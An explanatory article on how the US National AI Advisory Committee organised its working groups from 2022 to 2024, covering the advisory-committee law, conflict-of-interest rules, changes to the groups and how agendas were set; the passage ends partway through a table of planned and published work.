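# Working groups of the US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, 2022–2024: structure, agendas and drafting

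## What a working group was, and what it could not do

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a panel of outside experts that advises the US President on artificial intelligence. Congress called for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence authorisation. The Act also created the National AI Initiative, a federal programme meant to keep the country ahead in AI research, promote trustworthy AI, prepare the workforce and coordinate the research of civilian, military and intelligence agencies. From 2022 to 2024 the committee's members researched and drafted texts in small working groups, and the full committee then debated and voted on them in public.

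The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, the section that holds the founding provisions, directs the committee to advise the President and the National AI Initiative Office (NAIIO), which coordinates federal AI activity from the White House. Congress listed thirteen subjects for that advice, including US competitiveness, progress toward artificial general intelligence, legal accountability and the workforce. It also called for a report to the President and ten congressional committees within a year of the law's enactment, and at least every three years after that. The first deadline passed before the committee had any members.

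The Secretary of Commerce appoints the committee's members. In September 2021 the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for nominations, and it received 487 by the October deadline. Registered lobbyists could not serve (NIST, 2021). Commerce announced the 27 members on 14 April 2022, in NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. Miriam Vogel, head of the non-profit EqualAI, became chair, and James Manyika of Google became vice chair. The others came from universities, civil society, the AFL-CIO labour federation and many technology companies, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM, NVIDIA and Anthropic. Members served three-year terms and were unpaid, apart from travel expenses. One member, Zoë Baird, resigned in October 2022 to join the Commerce Department, which left 26.

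Congress had told the Initiative Office to give the committee technical and administrative support (*15 U.S.C. § 9412*), but the committee's charter, the founding document that a federal advisory committee must file before it may meet, assigned the work to NIST. According to the *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter*, signed in September 2021, NIST expected to spend about $300,000 a year and use one and a half staff positions. A NIST employee, the Designated Federal Officer, had to call or approve every meeting of the committee and its subcommittees, approve the agenda and attend. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that criticized the committee for not being open enough, reported that NIST announced a contract in July 2022 for the Institute for Defense Analyses to do research and draft reports for the committee.

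### Committee, subcommittee and working group

MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Vogel announced five working groups at the first meeting, on 4 May 2022, and that each member was to serve on two. A working group was a set of committee members who studied a subject and prepared texts for the rest of the committee. The statute gave it no mandate of its own, and it had no authority to advise the government. Only the full committee, with a quorum present, could adopt advice.

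Unlike the working groups, the law enforcement subcommittee (NAIAC-LE) was there because Congress had required it by name and told the committee's chair to establish it. It covered bias in policing technology (including facial recognition), data security, the adoption of AI by police and security agencies, and legal standards such as privacy and civil rights. Its members also had separate appointments. Vogel ratified its creation in May 2022, but it had no members until April 2023, according to the committee's report on Year 1 (May 2022 to May 2023) (NAIAC, 2023).

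The founding texts differ slightly on whom this subcommittee advises. Congress wrote that it shall advise the President, but NIST wrote in the charter that it shall do so "through the Committee". The difference matters because a subcommittee that advised the President directly would have counted as a separate advisory committee, with its own charter and public meetings.

### What the law let a group do in private

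That consequence comes from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which applies when Congress, the President or an agency sets up or uses a group to obtain advice. Such a group must generally meet in public. The General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees federal advisory committees, implements the Act through detailed regulations, 41 CFR Part 102-3.

GSA's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2001) was the governing text for nearly all of 2022 to 2024. GSA's *Updated rule modernizes Federal Advisory Committee Management processes* announced a revision and gave 2001 as the date of the last update. GSA's *Federal Management Regulation; Federal Advisory Committee Management; Planned Revision* (2025) dates the revised rule to 18 April 2024, a few weeks before the committee's second year ended.

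Under the 2001 text, a working group could meet privately on either of two grounds, which depend on different facts.

One ground for treating a group as outside the Act is that it reports to a parent advisory committee rather than directly to an agency or official. GSA classed such groups as subcommittees and said the Act generally did not cover them. The reasoning goes back to *National Anti-Hunger Coalition v. Executive Committee*, a 1983 case about a presidential survey of government costs. Task forces had gathered facts and written preliminary reports for the survey's executive committee, which everyone agreed the Act covered. The court held that the Act did not cover the task forces, even though they helped to formulate possible recommendations, because they were doing staff work for the body that gave the advice.

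GSA added the condition that the parent committee must deliberate on what a subcommittee sends it, and may not "rubber-stamp" it. The subcommittee's own meetings must be open if its recommendations go straight to an agency, or if the parent will adopt them without further deliberation. Otherwise the public could not observe the meeting where the real decision was made.

A meeting could also be exempt because of its purpose. GSA exempted "preparatory work", meaning meetings held solely to "gather information, conduct research, or analyze relevant issues and facts" before a committee meeting, or to draft position papers for the committee's deliberation. In its Year 1 report, NAIAC described groups designed to "gather information, conduct research, and analyze relevant issues and facts" and to draft materials for the committee's deliberation. NAIAC copied the exemption with light changes, replacing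 "position papers" with the looser "materials" and omitting "solely".

The borrowed wording shows that whoever wrote the passage knew which rule the groups relied on, so it is rather weak evidence of what happened in their meetings. The missing "solely" also matters, because GSA exempted each meeting individually, according to its purpose. A group that drafted on Monday and settled the committee's position on Tuesday could claim the exemption only for the Monday meeting.

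The number of people present did not always distinguish a working group from a meeting of the full committee. The committee had 26 members, and its charter set the quorum at thirteen when nobody had a conflict of interest. The largest Year 1 group, on trustworthy AI, had eleven listed members, plus Vogel and Manyika, who sat on every group ex officio. At full attendance, it had enough members for a quorum of the full committee. It was still a working group because its members met to prepare material for the committee to decide on later.

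The charter follows the same logic, and its ban on advising officials directly is best read as covering working groups, although it names only subcommittees. NIST reserved the power to establish "subcommittees, task forces, and working groups", then wrote that subcommittees must report back to the committee and must not give advice or work products directly to NIST, the Commerce Secretary, the Initiative Office or the President. GSA defines a subcommittee by whom it reports to, whatever it is called. A working group that advised officials directly would fall outside that definition, but it would also lose its exemption from the Act.

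Members could meet in private to hear briefings, read, analyse, argue over wording, produce a draft and handle administrative matters. But the committee could deliberate on the draft and adopt it only in public. That required at least 15 days' notice in the Federal Register, an open meeting, a chance for anyone to file a written statement, and detailed minutes within 90 days. An agency could close a meeting only on specific statutory grounds.

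Documents followed somewhat different rules from meetings. FACA lets the public inspect drafts and working papers prepared for an advisory committee or made available to it. GSA quoted a 1988 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel that this requirement does not cover a subcommittee's own material unless the full committee has used it. A group's draft therefore became a public record, at the latest, when the committee took it up. As written, the NAIAC charter gave broader access, with NIST also making the records of "informally established subcommittees" and "other subgroups" available for inspection, subject to the Freedom of Information Act.

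An outsider might struggle to distinguish drafting a position paper from deliberation, because people who draft one together have to settle on a position, at least provisionally. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* notes, in its discussion of the preparatory-work exemption, that critics have also raised doubts about email. The ambiguity was acceptable under the 2001 rule because the committee had to deliberate again in public.

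GSA has since narrowed the exemption. GSA's *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration’s Deregulatory Priorities* (2025) rewrote the regulation, effective 16 December 2025. The current text, in the eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), no longer mentions position papers and states that preparatory meetings do not include deliberation among members. GSA kept the other ground, subcommittee status, and groups like NAIAC's would now have to rely more on it.

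### A paper in a group's own name

In October 2023 the Working Group on Rights-Respecting AI published *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach* under its own name (Haven, O'Sullivan et al., 2023). The AI RMF is the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary guidance of January 2023 on managing the risks of AI systems. The group's four members wrote the paper, headed it "Proposal" and marked it non-decisional. They stated in a disclaimer that it explained concepts, made no formal recommendations and did not represent the views of the full committee.

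In the same month, the full committee issued recommendations under almost the same title. The first recommendation in NAIAC's *Implementing the NIST AI RMF with a Rights-Respecting Approach* (2023) is that federal agencies applying the framework in areas that touch civil rights should set their risk tolerance so that AI does not violate those rights. NAIAC (2025) kept recommendations separate from non-decisional documents on its web page, and NIST (2025) credits the October paper to the working group in its archive.

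So was the group's paper advice to the government? It depends on whether advice is a matter of form or of effect.

There is a decent case that the paper was advice, if it is judged by its effect. It concerned the use of NIST's own framework, and it appeared on ai.gov, a government website, where any official could read it and act on it. Most readers would see a proposal about how to implement federal guidance as advice, and a disclaimer doesn't change what the proposal is about. The disclaimer also doesn't fully answer the charter's prohibition, which covers "work products" as well as advice, because a non-decisional paper is still a work product.

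The formal reading still seems better. The charter forbids a group to provide its work *directly* to the agencies and the White House, but this paper appeared among the committee's publications, and the group tied its findings to a NAIAC discussion of 12 September 2023. The charter also requires the committee to adopt "recommendations" before anyone disseminates them, but sets no such condition for other documents. The committee issued its own recommendations on this subject, so the government had an official text to consult and did not need to treat the group's paper as one.

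On that reading, the paper was not advice in FACA's sense, and the group remained a working group. But that conclusion depends at least as much on the route the paper took as on its label. If the four members had sent the same pages, disclaimer included, to NIST and asked it to act on them, they would have been making recommendations directly to an agency, and GSA's rule would have required their meetings to be open to the public.

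### Conflicts of interest

Many members worked for companies with a large stake in federal AI policy, and how the ethics rules applied to them depended on the capacity in which they served. GSA distinguishes representatives, who speak for an outside interest and fall outside the federal ethics requirements, from special government employees, whom an agency appoints for their own expertise and who are subject to ethics regulations and some of the conflict-of-interest statutes. The NAIAC charter allowed for both. According to the Year 1 report, each member served as a special government employee. Manyika, for instance, sat on the committee as an individual expert and not as Google's delegate, which is exactly why his position at Google could disqualify him from a discussion. (The report also traces this status, and the minimum of nine members, to the statute. Both are in the charter.)

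Before appointment, candidates went through a security and conflict-of-interest review, filed a financial disclosure statement and certified that they were not registered lobbyists or foreign agents. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024), renewed that September, requires an annual confidential disclosure form and ethics training. Members speaking publicly in a personal capacity could mention their seat on the committee only with a disclaimer that the views were their own.

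The central rule comes from a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208. A member may not take part in a federal matter in which any of these has a financial interest:

- the member, or the member's spouse or minor child
- a general partner
- an organisation that the member serves as officer, director, trustee, partner or employee
- a prospective employer

A separate ethics regulation also covers other people in the member's household, close relatives, the employer of a spouse or parent, anyone the member worked for in the past year, and organisations in which the member is active.

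A member with a financial interest in a matter before the committee had to withdraw from both the deliberation and the vote, unless an exception applied or the government had granted a waiver. This rule covered general policy as well as matters concerning particular parties, such as a contract. The exceptions must have mattered in practice, because almost any broad policy on AI affects the finances of Microsoft or NVIDIA, and a rule without exceptions would have excluded many of the members. Under the charter, members with a conflict did not count toward the quorum, which kept recusals from stopping the committee's work. If six of the 26 members had to withdraw, ten of the remaining twenty could still act.

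It is less clear how far these rules reached into the working groups. The Year 1 report's instruction to withdraw mentions only the committee's deliberations and votes, which came at the end of the process, but the underlying prohibition is on participating in the matter at all. A member who drafted a text about a contract with their own employer would therefore seem to breach it while still in the working group.

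## How the subjects were divided among groups

NAIAC divided its work among five groups in May 2022, planned nine focus areas in June 2023, and had five new groups by February 2024. Only the first of these three divisions followed the statute's list of subjects.

### Five groups, May 2022

According to FedScoop's *National AI Advisory Committee establishes 5 working groups*, Vogel told the first meeting that the committee would "initially" work through five groups, which left room to change them. Each member's two group assignments reflected their stated interests and expertise. NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023) ties each group to numbered duties from Congress's list of thirteen subjects.

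| Group | Remit | Statutory duties | Chair | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | Leading in trustworthy AI; ways to assess and govern it | 10 (societal issues), 12 (accountability and legal rights) | Victoria Espinel | 11 |
| Research and development | US leadership in research; a long-term vision for investment | 1 (competitiveness and investment), 3 (state of the science) | Ayanna Howard, Ashley Llorens | 9 |
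| Workforce | Preparing and educating workers for AI in every region | 4 (workforce), 13 (opportunity across regions) | Trooper Sanders | 9 |
| Competitiveness | The Initiative Office; coordination of federal AI work; legal obstacles to government leadership | 2 and 5–9 (the National AI Initiative and government operations) | Yll Bajraktari | 9 |
| International cooperation | Aligning policy and standards with allies; lowering trade barriers | 11 (international cooperation) | Zoë Baird, then Keith Strier | 10 |

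The group sizes include the chairs and date from May 2023, after Baird had left. They add up to 48, two seats for each of the 24 members other than Vogel and Manyika, whose ex officio seats are not counted. If Baird also had two assignments, there were 50 seats at the start, but NAIAC lists Baird only under international cooperation, so it isn't clear which other group lost a member.

Each of the thirteen duties went to exactly one group. The competitiveness group had six and the international cooperation group had one. Five of the six concerned how well the National AI Initiative was working and could reasonably go together.

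Because of the double assignments, any two groups had at least one member in common, even without counting the chair and vice chair. The research and development group shared four members with the trustworthy AI group, but only one with the workforce group (Haniyeh Mahmoudian of DataRobot) and one with the competitiveness group (Jack Clark of Anthropic).

### Nine focus areas, June 2023

On 22 June 2023, the month after the Year 1 report came out, NIST announced in *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report* that NAIAC had "completed plans to realign its working groups". The announcement listed nine focus areas. Neither NIST nor NAIAC explained which old group became which new one, so the connections below are inferred from names, remits and later membership.

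| Focus area, June 2023 | Closest group in 2022 | Closest group in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI futures: sustaining innovation | Research and development | AI futures |
| AI in work and the workforce | Workforce | AI in work and the workforce |
| AI regulation and executive action | Trustworthy AI, competitiveness | None clear |
| Engagement, education and inclusion | Workforce | Education and awareness |
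| Generative and next-generation AI: safety and assurance | Trustworthy AI | Safety, trust and rights |
| Rights-respecting AI | Trustworthy AI | Safety, trust and rights |
| International arena | International cooperation | International collaboration |
| Procurement of AI systems | Competitiveness, loosely | None clear |
| AI and the economy | None clear | AI futures |

The nine focus areas on the new list were probably working groups, although NIST did not call them groups or name any chairs or members. The committee had created one group for each focus area in 2022, and the group that published the October 2023 paper on rights-respecting AI used one of the nine names.

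Trustworthy AI, the largest of the original groups, broke up. Its remit had included civil rights, technical safety and regulation, and each of these now had its own heading. Education also separated from the workforce group. Workforce and international cooperation were otherwise largely unchanged, and competitiveness no longer appeared in any title.

The new list followed the statute less closely than the old one. Procurement and generative AI are not among the statute's thirteen duties, although both would fit under broader ones, such as government operations and the state of the science. The new list was also less tidy, with next-generation AI appearing in two of the nine titles, under innovation in one and safety in the other.

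The nine groups must have been fairly small. The rights-respecting group, the only one whose size is known, had four members. If 24 members had still served on two groups each, the average group would have had just over five members, compared with almost ten before.

### Five groups again, early 2024

By 22 February 2024, the chairs of five groups were reporting to the committee, according to NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024). NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) gives the groups' membership as of April.

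| Group | Chairs | Other members | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI futures: preparedness, opportunities and competitiveness | Haniyeh Mahmoudian, Ramayya Krishnan | Jack Clark, David Danks, Ashley Llorens, Swami Sivasubramanian | 6 |
| AI in work and the workforce | Amanda Ballantyne, Trooper Sanders | Fred Oswald, Reggie Townsend | 4 |
| AI education and awareness | Susan Gonzales, Reggie Townsend | Ayanna Howard, Jon Kleinberg | 4 |
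| International collaboration | Victoria Espinel, Navrina Singh | David Danks, Christina Montgomery, Keith Strier | 5 |
| Safety, trust and rights | Janet Haven, Daniel Ho, Christina Montgomery | Paula Goldman, Ashley Llorens, Liz O'Sullivan | 6 |

The committee was down to 23 members. Bajraktari, Sayan Chakraborty of Workday and the law professor Frank Pasquale had left since the Year 1 report. Vogel and Manyika are not in the table, and the other 21 members held 25 seats. Danks, Llorens, Montgomery and Townsend were in two groups each and everyone else was in one, so the old rule of two groups per member no longer applied.

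This made the structure flatter and the groups less connected. Eleven of the 21 members chaired or co-chaired a group, compared with six of 24 in May 2023. Townsend belonged to both the work and education groups, but neither group shared a member with the other three.

The nine working groups probably became five between October 2023, when the rights-respecting group was still using its old name, and 22 February 2024. A Federal Register notice in November announced that the committee would meet on 13 December to discuss "each working group's goals and deliverables", but this could refer to either the nine old groups or the five new ones.

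The reason for the reduction in groups is also unclear. In its Year 2 report, NAIAC said only that AI had changed and that the committee had adapted its structure to the needs of federal policymaking, which could equally be a reason to add groups. NAIAC may have had too few people for nine groups, since 25 seats would have averaged fewer than three per group. But members could also have taken on fewer seats because there were fewer groups to join.

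The groups' membership changed less than their titles. All four people in the 2024 work group had been in the original workforce group. Five of the six members of safety, trust and rights came from trustworthy AI. That earlier group had roughly reassembled after its break-up, although Espinel, its former chair, had moved to international collaboration. Five of the six members of AI futures came from research and development. Three of the five members of the international group had worked on that subject before, and two of the four education members came from the workforce group.

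On this evidence, the third structure was close to the first, with education added and competitiveness merged into another group. Regulation and procurement no longer had groups named after them. But work on a subject did not necessarily end when it lost its group, since the committee still had a recommendation on procurement awaiting publication in May 2024.

### What happened to competitiveness

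The Year 1 report has four themes for five groups, with no theme for competitiveness. That group's work probably went into the report under another heading.

FedScoop described the group as a response to China's strategy of leading the world in AI by 2030. The group was to examine how federal agencies were organised for that competition and make sure the Initiative Office had the staff and resources to coordinate them. Its chair, Bajraktari, who ran the Special Competitive Studies Project, told the first meeting that the group would look at "better coordination among federal agencies".

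In the Year 1 report, seven of the ten actions under the trustworthy AI theme concern federal leadership, funding and coordination, which was almost exactly the competitiveness group's remit. They include funding the Initiative Office so that it can carry out its full mission, filling vacant AI posts in the White House and creating a council on emerging technology.

NAIAC wrote that all five groups had developed the report's content, but did not credit individual items to particular groups. The trustworthy AI group may have written some of the seven actions itself. Espinel, Goldman and Ho belonged to both groups, so they could easily have carried proposals from one to the other.

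Some of the confusion comes from the name of the competitiveness group, which dealt mainly with the organisation of government. The statutory duty that mentions US competitiveness, the first of the thirteen, went to the research and development group. In October 2022 the committee held an expert panel on each of its five subjects, and the panel on competing globally was about government coordination.

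Competitiveness returned in 2024 in the full title of the AI futures group, but of the old group's nine members, only Clark was in the new one. Bajraktari had already left the committee and is not on its voting roll of 22 February. AI futures planned to work on science, hardware and measuring AI's economic effects. Most of its members came from the research group, which had held the statutory duty on competitiveness all along. The running of the National AI Initiative was the subject that lost its group, and no group in the 2024 structure was an obvious place for it.

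### The law enforcement subcommittee's groups

The law enforcement subcommittee divided its work separately. Until spring 2024, it had fixed groups, each with a theme. On 5 April, it announced a move to temporary groups, each with a project, according to NAIAC's *Law Enforcement Subcommittee Meeting Minutes* (2024). Members would volunteer to lead a group based on their expertise and interests, and the group would dissolve once it had finished or tabled its project.

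The subcommittee had five active groups that day. Three were original: identification and surveillance, performance and bias, and process. The two new groups, on accountability and officer training, were the first under the project model. The Year 2 report lists only four groups, omitting performance and bias. A later copy of the committee's web page lists three, omitting process as well.

The new rule probably explains why the number of groups fell. On 5 April the subcommittee approved the process group's recommendation on public reporting of high-risk AI and most of the performance and bias group's package on testing police AI in the field, so both groups had completed a substantial piece of work. NAIAC does not say that either dissolved for this reason. The explanation also fits the identification and surveillance group, which was still finalising its recommendations on facial recognition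 in April and appears in the later list.

The subcommittee's groups shared members much more than the main committee's did. The four groups in the Year 2 report had three to five members each, and eight people filled their sixteen seats. Jennifer Eberhardt, a Stanford psychologist, and Farhang Heydari, a law professor at Vanderbilt, each served on three. Ballantyne, who also sat on the main committee, and Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union were the only two of the subcommittee's ten members without a group, though Bhandari later joined the accountability group.

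### From late 2024 to 2026

The main committee's five groups lasted at least into the final months of the Biden administration. A copy of NAIAC's web page from that time, *National AI Advisory Committee*, lists them with the same chairs and members as in April. One group's title had changed slightly, to "Rights, Trust and Safety".

The committee had grown in the meantime. The Commerce Department appointed Aneesh Chopra, Christopher Howard, Angie Cooper and Beth Cobert in September 2024 (ExecutiveGov, *Commerce Department Names New National AI Advisory Committee Members*, 2024). They had three-year terms, with the possibility of a second. The web page lists none of them in a working group.

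Late in 2024 the committee set up a group outside the five to write a report for the incoming Trump administration, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (2025). The arrangement was much like the law enforcement subcommittee's new model of a group with a single project. The committee approved the draft on 28 January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Fed AI Committee Offers Recommendations for Trump*. NAIAC's *Draft Agenda* (2025) still lists working group updates among the purposes of that day's meeting, but the report is the only item of business on the timetable.

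The report's ten topics did not match the five groups. They included workforce, literacy, science, health, small business and law enforcement, but international cooperation and competitiveness had no heading. A person familiar with the report had nonetheless put competitiveness first among the committee's priorities in speaking to Nextgov/FCW.

The terms of all 23 remaining original members, including Vogel and Manyika, ended in April 2025. That left only the four members appointed in September 2024, whose terms ran until September 2027. The charter required at least nine, so the committee needed reappointments or new members to continue. NIST (2025) invited nominations in a Federal Register notice that month. In a later bulletin, NIST asked for nominations again and said that members might advise on topics from America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration had published in July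 2025.

The committee still exists in law because Congress exempted it from the section of the Federal Advisory Committee Act that normally ends a committee after two years unless the government renews it, as PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §9414* notes. It is harder to tell whether the committee is still active. In July 2026, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page listed no scheduled meetings or working groups and was still seeking nominations. NIST gives out the names of current members only on request, by email, and the last published terms on the law enforcement subcommittee ended in March 2026.

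## How the groups chose their agendas

Each working group had a broad subject, such as the workforce, and its members chose which topics to take up within it. They drew on the duties Congress had listed, their own priorities, testimony from outsiders, and events such as the release of ChatGPT. Congress's list mattered most in Year 1. The other influences are harder to separate, because members invited most of the people who testified and everyone was reacting to the same events.

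### Starting from the statute

At a public event on 26 April 2023, the day after the committee discussed its draft Year 1 report, Vogel said that members wanted to spend their first year on the areas Congress had named (Brookings, *The Future of AI*, transcript, 2023). Each group invited experts "on areas where we intended to focus within our first year". The committee began discussing proposals at its next meeting.

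The groups had their subjects before they heard from experts in Palo Alto on 12 October 2022. NAIAC's Year 1 report records that the experts spoke on five panels, which matched the five groups. Their testimony could therefore affect what the groups proposed more than what they studied.

| Group | Panellists | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | Renée Cummings (University of Virginia), Kadija Ferryman (Johns Hopkins), Michele Gilman (University of Baltimore) | How government can promote fair and unbiased AI |
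| Research and development | Catherine Aiken (Georgetown), Percy Liang (Stanford), Deirdre Mulligan (Berkeley) | Access to research; the gap between universities and industry |
| Workforce | Randi Weingarten (American Federation of Teachers), Karen Levy (Cornell), Daniel Chasen (HR Policy Association) | Effects on jobs such as nursing and teaching; workers' say in how employers use AI |
| Competitiveness | Will Hurd (former congressman), Tara Murphy Dougherty (Govini), Brian Drake (Accrete AI), Andrei Iancu (former head of the patent office) | Coordination among civilian agencies; intellectual property |
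| International cooperation | Gerard de Graaf (European Union), Cameron Kerry (Brookings) | Work with allies, privacy law, standards |

Some of this testimony reached the Year 1 report. NAIAC cited the trustworthy AI panel at least three times in its case for sociotechnical research, which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions around them. It cited the panel, for example, to support the claim that the government had no system for identifying such research in its own AI funding. The resulting recommendation appeared under the research theme, so testimony on one group's subject had informed work on another's, perhaps through the four members the groups shared.

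### What members brought with them

Several Year 1 proposals came from organizations where members had worked. NAIAC recommended a university for digital civil servants and a multilateral AI research institute, citing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had proposed both in 2021. Bajraktari had been that commission's executive director, and Danks had advised it. NAIAC also reported that 13 of 23 large agencies known to use AI had failed to publish the required inventory of their systems. That figure came from a Stanford paper that Ho had co-written.

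In an individual statement for the report, Clark wrote that "you can't manage what you can't measure" and that much of what the committee recommended was aimed at better measurement. The committee proposed, for example, an observatory to measure progress in AI. Clark's next group, AI futures, planned in 2024 to work on measuring AI's effects on the economy.

Gonzales had founded a non-profit, AIandYou, to teach marginalised communities about AI. At the Brookings event she said that debate about AI education covered schoolchildren and doctoral students but missed workers, who needed to understand the basics. Congress's list of duties only partly covered this concern, since its workforce duty is more about job training and displacement than public understanding. Education still became its own focus area two months after the event, and NAIAC recommended a national literacy campaign that November.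 By early 2024 Gonzales was co-chairing the education group.

NAIAC did not say who proposed each agenda item, so other members may also have wanted them. Still, the items match particular members' interests closely enough that those interests probably explain a good part of the agenda.

### The dispute over rights

Four members openly tried to change the committee's direction. In *Member Perspective*, a joint statement published on 24 April 2023, Haven, O'Sullivan, Ballantyne and Pasquale argued that the committee should base all its work on civil and human rights.

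The four welcomed many of the Year 1 recommendations as answers to immediate needs but thought the committee also needed core values that would hold up as the technology changed. They had urged it to adopt a rights-based framework like the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. They called the committee report's mention of the Blueprint "insufficient".

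They wanted US policy to put rights ahead of "corporate concerns". AI companies had amassed so much money, data, computing power and talent that, in their view, executive orders and agency action would not be enough. Congress should legislate, starting with data privacy, and the country needed public-interest audits and impact assessments that could lead to redress. They also listed gaps in the committee's own agenda:

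- the use of AI in criminal justice
- protection for workers, especially low-paid ones, whom algorithms hire, monitor and fire
- the effects of AI on care work, education, health care, public benefits and housing

Finally, they wrote that members disagreed about how to govern AI, and that the public deserved to see those differences and respond to them.

The criticism was mostly fair. NAIAC listed "core beliefs" in the introduction to its Year 1 report that follow the Blueprint's five principles almost one by one: safe systems, protection from discrimination, privacy, notice, and recourse to a human. The committee accepted these principles, but they had little visible effect on its recommendations. Only one of its 24 recommended actions has civil rights in its title, a request for enough resources to enforce those rights.

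Six other members wrote individual statements for the same part of the report. None replied to the four, but their emphasis was different. Espinel, who ran a software trade association, wanted more organisations to adopt NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Montgomery described IBM's support for risk-based regulation, and Chakraborty wanted "balanced" rules that would build trust while leaving room for innovation. The members did not debate in the report whether to start from risk, which allows a harm to be weighed against a benefit, or from rights, which rules out some uses however beneficial they are.

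On 22 June 2023, about two months after the statement, NIST's list of new focus areas included "rights-respecting AI", a phrase the four had used twice. The resulting group had four members, including Haven and O'Sullivan. The other two may have been Ballantyne and Pasquale, but this is unconfirmed. The group's October 2023 paper was something of a compromise, since it applied the framework Espinel favoured to the values the four wanted.

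The four also got the law enforcement subcommittee they had asked for, but they deserve little credit for it. Its members were appointed the same month, after a selection process that must have begun earlier.

A year later, NAIAC's Year 2 report presented the statement as an achievement, listing it as a "NAIAC action" beside passages on civil rights and workers' rights from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI of 30 October 2023. This is weak evidence that the statement influenced the order, because the White House had published the Blueprint six months before the four members wrote it.

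### Whom the committee heard in Year 2

The committee held four briefings on 20, 22 and 27 June 2023. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee July Updates* (2023) described them as covering topics of interest for the committee's second year. The 27 speakers came from civil rights organisations such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP, groups such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, and unions, and none represented a technology company.

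The four sessions came too late to determine the new set of groups. Two of them had not yet taken place when NIST announced on 22 June that the committee had finished planning its realignment. The speakers could more plausibly have influenced what each group did next.

On 19 July the committee met to discuss each group's goals and deliverables. The Federal Register notice allowed 90 minutes, including about ten for public comments. If all nine groups reported, each had less than nine minutes, so most of the planning must have happened elsewhere.

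The June briefings probably led to one document, the findings NAIAC published in November 2023 on how AI affects women and Asian, Black, disabled, Indigenous, Latino and LGBTQ+ Americans. Organisations representing each of these groups had spoken in June.

Other testimony had less effect. Keith Kupferschmid, head of the Copyright Alliance, wrote to the committee in February and March 2023 and, apparently as a result, spoke at its September briefing on copyright and generative AI. But NIST's *Archived Information* (2025), a list of the committee's publications up to 21 January 2025, includes no title on copyright.

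Some of the outside speakers also came from the same organizations as committee members. Two of the union speakers in June were from the AFL-CIO, where Ballantyne worked. A speaker on copyright came from Espinel's trade association, and an August panel on AI's benefits to humanity included a colleague of Montgomery's at IBM. This was not improper, but it makes testimony a less independent source of ideas than it first appears.

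In July 2024 the committee held three more days of listening sessions. NAIAC's *Listening Session Minutes* (2024) cover the second day, when Vogel again asked community leaders for their priorities. Only six committee members attended. Three of the five speakers had also appeared in June 2023. They now had federal rules to discuss, and some of their requests were much more specific. For example, Amalea Smirniotopoulos of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund wanted conditions on the waivers that let agencies skip minimum safeguards for AI affecting people's rights. That October NAIAC published proceedings on AI, civil society and human rights, probably based on these sessions, but it made no recommendation on the subject between then and January 2025.

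### ChatGPT and the executive order

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the expert panels, none of which had been about generative AI. By the following spring, members could hardly avoid the subject. Townsend told the Brookings audience that it was a "watershed moment", partly because a much better model had followed about four months after the first.

In the Year 1 report, NAIAC promised to work on generative AI, realign its groups and look for faster ways to give advice. Goldman hoped the committee would publish what it learned "on an ongoing basis". It did so in Year 2, issuing short documents throughout the year as well as its annual report. The short documents included an explanatory text on generative AI in August 2023 and a recommendation in October on the risks of widely available models.

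Public debate about existential risk from AI also reached the agenda. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell spoke at the August panel on AI's benefits to humanity. In October NAIAC said in a statement that arguments about existential risk should not distract from AI's opportunities or its existing risks.

Executive Order 14110 gave the groups a government text to work from. NAIAC issued a statement of support in November 2023 and a recommendation on the new AI Safety Institute at NIST in December. In February 2024 the education group planned to turn its broad advice on literacy into more specific recommendations based on the order, and by May it had chosen six sections to work on. Working from the order made the group's advice easier for officials to use while the order was in force, but it also tied the group's agenda to a document the next president could revoke, as Donald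 Trump did in January 2025.

### From plan to publication in 2024

According to the NAIAC minutes of 22 February 2024, the AI Futures group planned to study how AI could speed up scientific discovery. It published on the subject about three months later. Congress had asked for advice on the state of the science *of* AI, which is a different subject, so the statute probably wasn't the main reason for this choice.

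The group held its first panel on science the same day:

- Jeff Dean of Google called for joint research by universities, government and companies.
- Anima Anandkumar of Caltech showed how AI could speed up scientific modelling and the design of medical devices.
- Ece Kamar of Microsoft wanted AI that could connect natural phenomena at different scales, but warned that adversaries might misuse powerful models.
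- Rachel Mandelbaum of Carnegie Mellon said that better AI tools and education would help scientists use the huge datasets that major US investments produce.
- Kevin Murphy of NASA described how AI could open scientific data to the public.

Three of the five worked at the same organisation as a committee member: Dean with Manyika, Kamar with Llorens, and Mandelbaum with Krishnan. Llorens and Krishnan both belonged to the AI futures group.

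In the discussion afterwards, Llorens asked the committee to consider the scope of the National AI Research Resource, a programme to give researchers computing power and data. Sanders wanted the social sciences included. A second panel on 16 April had speakers from the National Institutes of Health, Johnson & Johnson, the defence research agency DARPA, Stanford and Berkeley. In May NAIAC published findings on AI in science and medicine and a separate set of recommendations on scientific progress.

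Few of the other plans from early 2024 got as far. The table compares these plans with the document titles in NIST's archive, so it could omit a subject that NAIAC covered briefly in a document about something else.

| Planned subject | Group | Published by 21 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI for science | AI futures | Findings and recommendations, May 2024 |
| Hardware development | AI futures | Nothing |
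| Measuring AI's effects on the economy | AI futures | Nothing |
| AI safety and how to test for it | Safety, trust and rights | Findings and recommendations, May 2024 |
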